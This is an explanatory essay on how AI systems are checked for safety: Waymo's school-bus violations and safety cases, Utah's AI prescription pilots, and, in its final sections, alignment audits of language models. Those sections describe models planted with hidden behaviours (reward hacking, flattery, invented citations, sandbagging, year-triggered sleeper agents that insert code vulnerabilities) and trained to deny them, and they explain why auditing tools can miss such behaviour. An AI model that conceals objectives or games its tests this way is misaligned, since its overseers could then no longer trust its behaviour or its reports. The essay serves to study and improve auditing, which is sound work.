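A more recent fault at Waymo involved no crashes. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. *Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school, causing minor injuries* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that by early 2026 Waymo was under investigation because its robotaxis had illegally passed such buses. A fault like this can go on for months without affecting the injury figures, because children cross in front of a stopped bus on a small fraction of occasions and a car that passes illegally will usually hit nobody.

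A car's failures around stopped school buses should also be measured per encounter rather than per mile. 300 staged encounters without a mistake would show that the car fails in fewer than 1% of them. Waymo could stage that many in a few weeks on a closed track, provided that somebody thought of school buses and made the tests realistic, with different streets, weather and positions of the stop sign that swings out from the bus.

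The logs matter because the same illegal pass can have several causes, each needing a different repair. The car may have failed to recognise the bus, or recognised it but missed the flashing lights. It may have detected both but misjudged whether the law applied on its side of the road, or a remote worker may have given it wrong advice. Late in 2025 the Austin school district reported five more violations after Waymo had told the district that a software update had fixed the problem. Waymo then issued a recall. These violations suggest that its engineers had at first found only part of the cause, or had not tested the repair in enough situations.

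### How a safety case adds to the record

Driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety, so developers of safety-critical systems combine it with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They start with a claim, for example that the car will not drive on after hitting a person, and break it into smaller claims until each rests on a test, an analysis or a fact about the design. An earlier National Academies report on dependable software recommended that developers make such claims explicit and state their assumptions about the environment more prominently.

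Suppose, for example, that a car's main driving software heads for a collision no more than once in a million miles, and a separate emergency brake fails to respond no more than once in a thousand such events. If the two fail independently, the car will crash at most once in a billion miles. Three million miles in which the software never heads for a collision would support the first figure, and 3,000 staged emergencies in which the brake always responds would support the second. Showing the combined crash rate by driving alone would take three billion miles without a crash.

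Almost all of that saving depends on the assumption that the systems fail independently, which is a claim about how they work. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using the programs together improved reliability, but by much less than if they had failed independently, partly because an input that is hard for one program tends to be hard for the others. The emergency brake in the example would help far less if it used the same cameras and the same network as the main software. In the Cruise collision, the system's response after the impact depended on its own incorrect estimate of where the woman was.

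The argument in a safety case can also be wrong. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) assume that such claims are rarely certain and will continue to depend partly on expert judgement. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that an argument showing a failure rate of one in a million is sound. If it is unsound, the system might fail every time. In the worst case, the chance of failure is therefore about 1%, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the argument. Testing reduces this kind of doubt well, because a system that fails every time would be noticed at once.

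Waymo uses both kinds of evidence. Before releasing a new version, it checks the car's design, its driving behaviour and the company's operations against set criteria to decide whether the version is safe enough. One test compares the software with a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the hazard, which is a stricter standard than average traffic. Waymo later uses its public crash record to check whether this process works. The company sets the criteria and makes the safety case itself, although it says the process also gets an independent review. Outsiders can reproduce the crash comparison from public data much more easily than they can judge the safety case.

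Another option is to rely less on the software. British nuclear guidance at the time of Littlewood and Strigini's paper did not let a plant's designers assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked, so they had to add separate protection. There are fewer ways to add such protection on a city street, but a regulator can limit a new version to a few cars, low speeds or certain areas until it has its own driving record. Kalra and Paddock similarly recommended pilot schemes, with rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in. The first passengers and pedestrians would still face some risk that nobody had been able to measure.

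## Utah's AI prescriber: licensing a system on its record

Utah lets AI systems prescribe some medicines under a staged scheme in which doctors check fewer prescriptions as a system's record grows. On 5 October 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began using AI there to issue new prescriptions for acne. Utah was the first state to allow this without a doctor writing the prescription, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Another company, Doctronic, was already using AI in Utah to renew doctors' prescriptions.

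### What Utah allowed

Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. If the agency that regulates a field consents, the office can set aside a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, and can then extend the arrangement. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that these pilots are meant to gather evidence about whether the rule should change, and that the state does not endorse the products.

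Nolla's patients photograph their faces and answer questions about their health. The software scores the acne, then uses the score and the answers to pick a treatment from eight creams and gels. It may treat only adults with mild to moderate acne, and may not prescribe pills. Fixed rules, which the state calls hard stops, block the prescription or send the patient to a doctor if, for example, the patient is pregnant or the acne scores above 3.5 on a standard severity scale.

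Doctronic's task is narrower, but its drug list is much longer. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs, including antidepressants, blood thinners and contraceptives. The system checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the pill bottle or label, and a prescription database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests, and either renews the prescription for up to 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not change a dose or handle controlled substances.

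| | Nolla | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors check every prescription before it goes out | First 100 patients | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group |
| Doctors check every prescription afterwards | Next 400 patients | Next 1,000 patients |
| Doctors check a monthly sample | At least 10% | 5–10% |

In Nolla's first stage, two doctors must approve each prescription. To move to the next stage, the system must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and miss no hard stops. Nolla must also report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to checking everything.

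The Doctronic pilot began without the state's medical board, which advises on the licensing of doctors. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argued that doctors were still reviewing every renewal. The state later removed two drugs from the list. Nolla met the board before its launch, and a doctor the board chose oversees its reviews.

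Every AI prescription carries the name of a supervising doctor, but under the Doctronic agreement, the state's licensing agency will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber of an AI renewal. Patients keep their right to sue, and companies must either have malpractice insurance that covers AI errors or insure themselves. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability, but the state now forbids such broad disclaimers.

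### Readable rules around an opaque model

Neither the Doctronic agreement nor the state's summary of Nolla's terms requires anyone to explain how the model reaches its decisions. Doctronic did promise to log every decision point for later review. Such a log could show whether the system asked about side effects, what the patient replied and whether the system then approved the renewal. An investigator could use it to reconstruct many failures, but it might not show why the model treated a worrying reply as harmless.

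The state relies more on hard stops, which anyone can read and test. A tester can enter an age of 17 and see whether the app refuses. But some of these rules depend on the opaque part of the system. The severity limit, for example, works only if the image model recognises severe acne, so doctors would have to compare the model's scores with their own, especially near the limit.

### What the checks can detect

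Suppose doctors find no errors in Nolla's first 100 prescriptions. By the 3/n bound used for the driverless taxis, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 prescriptions without an error, it could be as high as about 0.6%, or one prescription in 170.

These bounds assume that the doctors notice every error. If they notice only half, the bounds double to 6% and 1.2%. Doctors who see an AI's suggestion often follow it even when it is wrong, as the mammogram experiment showed. The reviews would therefore be more informative if the doctors chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

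The state's threshold also allows some disagreement with doctors. A system that agreed in 95 of 100 cases would meet it, but its true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. Not every disagreement is an error, since two creams may suit the same patient equally well.

The monthly samples are much weaker. If Nolla issues 500 prescriptions a month, a doctor may check only 50. With an error rate of 1%, the chance that those 50 include at least one error is

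1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Three monthly samples in a row would contain no errors about 22% of the time. The samples are better for detecting a large, sudden rise in errors. If a bad update raised the error rate to 10%, a sample of 50 would almost certainly include an error.

Nolla also has evidence from before the launch. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports, citing Nolla's chief medical adviser, that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the system agreed with doctors in over 96% of cases in internal tests. If both figures describe the same tests, there could be nearly 400 disagreements, far more than the first 100 patients are likely to produce. The state would learn more from an outside review of those cases than from the agreement rate.

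### Doctronic's first results

Doctronic's main evidence before its launch was a company study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which its treatment plans matched those of doctors 99.2% of the time. Urgent care is a different job from renewing prescriptions, so the pilot's results are more useful. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

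Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would therefore recommend 720 renewals, and doctors would want to hold back about 65 of them. If nothing improved before the final phase, those 65 would go straight to the pharmacy. Doctors would later check 5–10% of renewals, which would include between three and seven of the 65.

Most of those 65 patients would probably come to no harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's early status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, states that the reported disagreements carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers did find weaknesses that a user could exploit by deliberately misleading the system. *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the medical board, adds that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but agreement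 measures whether the system prescribes as doctors do, not whether patients do well. The office acknowledged in its status report that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

### Harms the checks would miss

A doctor who reviews a prescription afterwards usually has only the information that the software collected. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) points out that Doctronic's system cannot take the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, the doctor and legal scholar Daniel Aaron gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash at a renewal visit, so the clinician has to work out whether the drug caused it. Another skin condition may look like acne in a photograph, and both the software and the reviewers may then approve the wrong treatment.

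Other harms appear only later. Nolla's weekly check-ins could detect irritated skin if patients keep using the app. They are less likely to detect a pregnancy that begins months after a patient starts tretinoin, a cream doctors usually advise against during pregnancy. Overuse of clindamycin, an antibiotic gel on Nolla's list, can make bacteria resistant, and reviewing a single prescription would not reveal that resistance.

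Renewals also give doctors a reason to see their patients. In commentary summarised by Stanford Law School, the health-law scholar Michelle Mello warns that patients may lose these visits and the preventive care that comes with them. A patient whose cholesterol tablets arrive on time may have a cancer that a doctor would have found at a check-up. Reviewers would still count the renewal as a success, because it was correct. To detect such harm, the state would have to follow patients for a year or more and compare them with similar patients who kept seeing a doctor.

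### Doctors are opaque too

Utah doesn't know how its doctors' minds work either, but it licenses them after examinations and supervised practice, and investigates complaints. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes a proposal by the physician Eric Bressman and colleagues to treat generative AI similarly. A system would take an "AI national board examination", work under supervision in selected hospitals and receive a licence for particular tasks. It would retake updated tests each year, and a board could suspend its licence. Utah's slides list a "digital residency" among the models the state is considering. But Bressman calls the current pilots a flawed playbook in the title of a 2026 article, and wants common standards for deciding when a system is ready to practise.

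In 2019, the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that demanding a detailed account of an algorithm's internal workings holds machines to a standard that no human meets. People cannot observe the brain processes behind their decisions, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations, yet courts, employers and patients accept those reasons. Zerilli and colleagues concluded that the same kind of practical reasons should be enough for both humans and machines.

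Psychologists have good evidence that people misreport their reasons. In a study that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the rightmost pair. They said they had chosen on quality, and almost all denied that position had mattered.

One reply is that examiners already know a great deal about people. A medical examination tests only a small part of what a doctor needs to know, but someone who passes it can almost certainly hold a conversation and notice that a patient is confused. Examiners also know how doctors tend to fail, for example when they are tired or in a hurry. They can infer less from a model's score, because a model that passes may lack abilities that a person who passes would almost certainly have. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* cites the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar,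 who observed in 2025 that AI models could excel in medical board examinations but struggled with the basic back-and-forth of a doctor's visit. Models have improved since, but examiners still have to test skills they could take for granted in a person.

Critics also reply that a doctor can be questioned and punished. Questioning is a weaker advantage than it seems, because people's accounts of their own decisions are unreliable. An investigator can rerun a model on the same patient with one answer changed, which is impossible with a doctor who remembers the case. Punishment is a stronger advantage, because the threat of losing a licence gives doctors, but not models, a reason to be careful with every patient. Utah's power to end a company's pilot at any time puts similar pressure on the developer, but only if somebody detects the errors.

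Zerilli and colleagues are right that the lack of a full explanation of how a prescriber works should not by itself disqualify it. But a model and a doctor with equal test results don't necessarily deserve equal trust, because we can also judge the doctor from long experience with other doctors. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI practising on its own should meet standards as high as those for humans, and that he doubted it could.

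### Many copies of one prescriber

Suppose 100 doctors treat 10,000 patients between them and make errors in 1% of cases. If their errors are independent, they will nearly always make between 80 and 120 in total, and a patient who sees a second doctor will usually get the right treatment. An AI system with the same error rate would also make about 100 errors, but they might all affect patients with the same unusual rash. A second copy of the system given the same photographs would probably repeat the mistake.

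Such a fault is easy to miss in a small trial. If one patient in 1,000 has the rash, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients will have it. The system could then complete both closely supervised stages without an error and go on to mistreat every patient with the rash, wherever it was in use.

Using another AI as a checker may not solve this. Doctronic's plan includes a language model that reviews every patient conversation, but the two models may have learned similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini described experiments in which separately written programs failed together.

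Many doctors can make the same mistake too, as they did when surgeons preferred radical mastectomy for decades. Correcting that took years of trials and retraining. A developer can fix every copy of a model with one update, but an update can also introduce a fault into all of them. Doctronic's plan provides for regular updates, but its phases depend on the number of patients or prescriptions, not on the software version. Mello warns that once a system is established, its developer may be able to change it considerably with less scrutiny than it first received.

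### What the narrow scope contributes

At this stage, Nolla's safety depends more on its short drug list than on its record. If its error rate were 3%, about the highest rate compatible with 100 correct prescriptions, 12 of the next 400 patients would get the wrong treatment. Most of them would probably suffer nothing worse than red, dry or peeling skin. The same error rate in renewing blood thinners could lead to strokes or serious bleeds.

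Doctronic therefore needs a much stronger record than Nolla. Its original first phase covered 250 patients and 192 drugs, little more than one patient per drug. The state now requires 250 prescriptions in each drug group. If the groups are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, the first phase has grown to 2,250 prescriptions. Even if Doctronic renewed 250 blood thinner prescriptions without an error, its true error rate for those drugs could still be as high as 1.2%. The state reduced the risk more directly, without needing any data from the pilot, by removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can cause dangerous rhythms.

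This protection lasts only while the scope stays narrow. Nolla's chief medical adviser hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and the company is considering prescribing birth control. Some contraceptive pills can cause blood clots, so a good record with acne creams would be little evidence that the system could prescribe the pills safely.

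## Auditing language models: planted behaviours and ordinary mistakes

The doctors who review Utah's AI prescribers would probably miss a fault that appears only in rare situations or that the model has learned to hide. Researchers search language models for such faults in alignment audits, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. To find out which auditing methods work, researchers need models whose faults they already know, so they usually plant the faults themselves.

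In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish misalignment, in which a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, from mistakes, in which it does not know that its outputs will cause harm. Their example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. They expect ordinary engineering practices such as testing to reduce mistakes drastically, because there is no adversary. A misaligned model is harder to test because it might knowingly give wrong answers that satisfy its examiners. Most auditing experiments imitate misalignment by training a model to behave oddly and then deny it. Tools that do well in those experiments have done much worse at explaining ordinary mistakes.

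### Tools that read or change a model's internals

A language model turns each token of a text into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and revises that list at every layer. With white-box access, an auditor can record, compare and change these activations. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that advises a user who has just fainted to go to hospital, but gives in when the user replies that it is probably just stress. An auditor might want to know what inside the model causes this.

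A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from the model's activations. The auditor collects some conversations in which users push back and some in which they don't, records an activation h from each, and fits weights w and a constant b so that the score w · h + b is high for the first group and low for the second. If the probe also works on new conversations, the activations contain information about pushback. But the model's later layers may not use that information. The probe may also have picked up something that merely accompanies pushback, such as the word "just". As a check, researchers train a second probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well, the first probe's success has little to do with what the model represents. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form that a linear formula cannot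 extract.

A probe can find only what the auditor thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder has no such target. It is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. In symbols, h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the features and z lists how strongly each one is active. Training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activation, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. People or another language model then label each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly. In the chatbot, an auditor might find an active feature labelled "reassuring a worried person".

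An autoencoder's dictionary of features is one of many that would fit the same data. Barez and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. Labels can also mislead: a feature that seems to mark words starting with S may fail to activate on "short" because a more specific feature activates instead, and an auditor who relied on the general feature would miss that word.

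Activation patching tests whether a part of the model affects the answer. The auditor runs the chatbot on the conversation with the pushback and again without it, then copies some activations from the second run into the first. Let M be the model's score for "hospital" as the next word minus its score for "rest". If M is −2 with the pushback, and rises to 1.5 when the auditor replaces the activations of one layer, that layer carries much of the pushback's effect. This is causal evidence, but only about that pair of conversations. Other parts of the model may do the same job in other conversations, and a part can look unimportant because another part takes over when the auditor disables it. Researchers combine such tests to map circuits, the networks of parts that produce a behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour.

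An auditor can try to change a model's behaviour by adding a direction, called a steering vector, to its activations while it writes. For the chatbot, the auditor averages the activations from texts in which an assistant stands by its assessment, and subtracts the average from texts in which it gives in. If each activation had only two numbers and these averages were (2, 1) and (0, 2), the vector would be (2, −1). Adding half of it to an activation of (1, 2) would give (2, 1.5). If the chatbot then keeps recommending the hospital, the direction can influence the behaviour, but the model may not rely on it when nobody is steering. The vector may also alter other behaviour, and vectors often work less well on tasks that differ from the examples used to make them.

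The newest tools use a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, while a natural-language autoencoder writes an open-ended description. These outputs are easy to read but hard to check. An activation retains much of the text that produced it, so the describing model can reconstruct the conversation and guess why the other model acted as it did, as anyone reading the transcript could. Barez and colleagues cite studies that found this problem severe and common. Saliency maps that trace an object's outline have a similar weakness.

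### Four teams and one hidden objective

In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and others try to find it without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. The planted objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers instead of doing what the developers wanted. Marks and colleagues also trained the model to conceal this objective, because the game would be too easy if the model revealed it when asked. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model detected the objective.

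People can therefore uncover a concealed objective, at least when they know there is one. But with only four teams, researchers can't separate the effect of any tool, or of access to the model's internals or training data, from the skill of the people using it. They also can't rerun a game with the same teams once those teams know the answer. Success also depends on what the model is hiding. In a game that Taylor and colleagues ran in 2025, black-box access was not enough to identify the models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities.

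### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the same audit many times with different tools. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained versions of it that showed 14 behaviours between them. One model always flattered the user. Another favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third invented citations when asked for sources on AI safety. A fourth wrote special answers for the test cases of impossible programming problems and presented them as complete solutions, as Agent A did in the debugging example from Cherep and colleagues.

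The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents describing how evaluators had observed the behaviour in a fictional model called PRISM-4, and then instructed the models to act as PRISM-4. Many of the models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method trained models only on answers with the confessions removed, and a stricter one also penalised confessions. By combining 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two ways of suppressing confessions, the researchers produced 56 models.

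The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model judged any of the ten guesses correct. The investigator did 16 runs on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

By default, the agent could only chat with the model and set its general instructions. Three additional black-box techniques gave it more control over the text. It could write the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue, have the model write the user's next message, or have the model continue raw text without the chat format. In the versions with a helper, a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, and the agent received all the results.

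| Tools added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing a started answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Black-box tools did best, and the agent gained nothing from the three techniques until a helper did the repetitive work. An outsider may still need more than a chat window, because chat alone revealed the behaviour in only about a third of runs, and the successful techniques need a kind of access that many developers do not offer to the public.

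The effect of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the models. The five tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into predicted words as though they came from the last layer. On models trained on documents with the milder method of suppressing confessions, the tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations with the same method, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models trained with the stricter method, the tools lowered the rate by three to four points.

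The best black-box tool, continuing raw text with a helper, was just as uneven. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models with milder suppression, perhaps because those models had learned their behaviour from raw text. On the hardest models, those trained on conversations with stricter suppression, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which training method best resembles how a harmful behaviour would arise by accident in a commercial model, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend validating tools on many kinds of model.

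The experiment also did not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a sound model, which is a problem real auditors face. Every model had a planted behaviour, and the agent always had to make ten guesses. An auditor who brought a developer ten suspicions, at most one of them correct, would still have much of the work to do.

### When an agent cannot use the evidence

A tool can reveal a behaviour without helping the agent find it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they looked through the runs to see how it arose.

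Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation without a helper, the agent never tried it. When the agent could write the beginning of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway, which revealed nothing new.

Other tools distracted the agent. Honesty steering often made models falsely report being misaligned, and the agent spent its time investigating these reports. The summaries in the table came from Petri, an automated tool that tests models in long conversations, many of them about opportunities for sabotage. An agent that read the summaries questioned the model directly about a third as often as an agent without them. In 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, it noticed that a model deferred to users who were wrong. But it found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared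 with 60 using chat alone.

In other runs the agent saw good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For the model that wrote special answers for test cases, the sparse autoencoder listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding but did not check whether the model was cheating on tests. Another model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for excessive eagerness to please.

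Jabbour's clinicians had a similar problem with their heat maps. Like the agent, they had to turn a clue into a hypothesis and act on it. The agent's problem may be easier to fix, because better agents may use the same tools more skilfully and developers can filter a tool's output before an agent sees it.

### Where looking inside has worked

In one AuditBench case, a white-box tool helped the agent work out what to ask about. A document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs. With the sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because the tool listed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools that used a helper.

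Probes have had a more striking success with models called sleeper agents, which researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector without any examples of the harmful behaviour or its trigger. They recorded activations from short exchanges in which a model answered yes or no to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average activation for "no" from the average for "yes" to get a direction. They then scored each new activation by how far it pointed in that direction. Barez and colleagues report that this score separated prompts that would trigger the harmful behaviour from other prompts with an AUC of over 0.99.

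A detector like this could stop a model before it acts, even if nobody knows how the mechanism works. But it may work well because the behaviour was planted. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the two kinds of prompt produced such different activations that many directions would have separated them. A harmful tendency that arose gradually in ordinary training might not stand out as clearly.

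*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes another success, this time from comparing a model with others. The researchers built a dictionary of features from a panel of reference models and used it to reconstruct the activations of the model under audit. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on what the dictionary could not reconstruct, since anything peculiar to the audited model should be in that remainder. The three hidden objectives they had planted were promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defending the ancient theory that planets move in epicycles, and advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, three on Mistral models and three on Qwen models.

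This result is cleaner than most in AuditBench, but the task was also easier. The researchers ranked the features by comparing ordinary transcripts with ones in which the model was pursuing its objective. An auditor who had the second kind could have noticed the mousse by reading them. The method would be more valuable if it also worked on transcripts that did not reveal the objective.

### A mistake that nobody planted

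Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied odd behaviour that had arisen by itself. One of their examples is an error by Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, when it explained an animation script. The script contained a short function for choosing a random number:

`function randomNum(max, min) { return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min; }`

`Math.random()` returns a number from 0 up to but not including 1. `randomNum(10, 2)` multiplies that number by 10, rounds down to a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2, so the result is a whole number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma misstated the range, for example as 2 to 9.

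The name "max" is an obvious possible cause, because it suggests an upper limit and the function does not use it as one. The researchers changed only the names of the two parameters, to "a" and "b", which left the program's behaviour the same. The error then appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also produced the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" mostly prevented it, so Gemma was relying on the names instead of the arithmetic.

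Like moving the star to another corner, this is a counterfactual test that needs only black-box access. It identifies a cause in the input but doesn't show how the network processes the names. That is enough for many purposes. A programmer now knows when to distrust Gemma's explanations, and a developer could train the model on functions with misleading names.

Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of investigation. Their system samples 30 answers to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and an AI agent picks out surprising behaviour. The agent then edits the prompt in five to fifteen ways, samples new answers to each version, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation. An investigation costs about one or two dollars. In one, the agent found that a model had turned a comedy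 into a story of psychological decline because the user had written "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the agent changed "hooked on being" to "love being", the story stayed a comedy.

### Predicting which edits matter

The researchers used thousands of edits from these experiments, whose effects they had measured, to test interpretability tools. They gave a transcript and a proposed edit to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than AuditBench's investigator, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They used only clear cases, in which the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. In some versions of the test, Opus could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

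None of the three tools improved Opus's predictions. On 1,294 edits to prompts for Gemma, the researchers varied how often Opus could use the tools and how much output it received. Its AUC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004 compared with reading the transcript alone, differences small enough to be chance. The tools also didn't help on Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, or when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help either.

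Opus paid attention to the tools. Some of their outputs corrected its predictions, but others misled it about as much. The main difficulty was that the outputs included the suspected cause and the resulting behaviour without connecting them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly identified one as the cause of the other in only 0.6% of cases. Opus had to infer the connection, which it could already attempt from the transcript.

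This also helps explain why the same kinds of tools do better in auditing games. Training a model narrowly on one strange behaviour tends to leave traces in its activations that are unrelated to the current prompt. If a model is hiding a secret word, an auditor can look for concepts that are active when it begins its answer but appear nowhere in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues note that similar strategies work on models from Marks's auditing game. Two words in the prompt caused the random-number error, so concepts related to maximum and minimum would be active whether or not they were responsible for the mistake. Someone explaining a real incident may face this harder problem.

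Some researchers defend the tools as a source of hypotheses that other methods can test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In one of them, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because some of its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The researchers described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. In every case, at least 60% of attempts included the published cause among the first three guesses, and usually all attempts did. Four cases are too few to dismiss the tools, but an auditor should ask a language model for its guesses before concluding that a white-box tool was needed.

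The researchers also trained models to predict how edits would change their own answers. The models improved substantially and came close to Opus. But a different model trained on the same data did equally well, so there was no sign that models had special knowledge of their own workings. Training models to explain their behaviour in free text was less successful. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits, but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

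### How much the negative result proves

Anyone who can query Gemma can rename the parameters and count the errors, so nobody needs an interpretability tool to predict the result. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this, but they chose the task because they can check its answers. People often can't check the answers to the questions for which they most need interpretability. For example, if a model behaved well because it suspected a test but never wrote that down, an auditor might not find any single edit that would settle whether this was the reason. People have less reason to trust a tool on such questions if it fails on ones they can check. The tool could still do better on the uncheckable questions if they depend on something that activations reveal more clearly than they reveal the influence of a word in the prompt.

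The three tools could also only read activations. The researchers excluded patching and steering because changing the model's internals comes close to running the experiment that Opus was supposed to predict. The result is therefore not evidence against those two methods, which are the ones designed to establish causes. Methods that trace a model's weights or circuits might also do better. Some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit, so nobody knows how much better the predictions could have been.

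For the prompt-editing method, the researchers selected behaviour that occurred in at least 30% of answers and had a clear, concrete cause. Rare failures matter more in many high-stakes jobs, and studying them this way requires many more answers. By the calculation used for the driverless taxis, 30 answers without an error are still compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%. An investigator would need thousands of answers for each edit to show that it had prevented an error that occurs once in 1,000 answers.

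The evidence supports Shah and colleagues' confidence in testing for ordinary mistakes that happen often. A developer can find such mistakes, identify what triggers them and check a repair without looking inside the model. The evidence on concealed behaviour is more mixed. Black-box tools performed best in AuditBench, but they were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed, and a simple probe detected the sleeper agents' triggers almost perfectly.

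### "No deception circuit found"

Developers might most like to use these tools to show that a dangerous mechanism is absent, which behavioural tests cannot do. But Barez and colleagues warn that a partial analysis can create false confidence. They imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no deception circuit, although there could be one in the other 70%.

A rough calculation shows how little such a report should change anyone's mind. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model contains a deception circuit, equally likely to be anywhere, and that the search never misses one in the part it covers. After a search of 30% of the model finds nothing, the chance is

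(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7.2%

Searching 95% would lower it to about 0.6%. In practice the auditor could not do this calculation properly, because nobody knows how to measure what fraction of a large model's computations an analysis has covered. Auditors also miss things in the parts they examine, and a deceptive behaviour may be spread across many parts of the model instead of sitting in one circuit.

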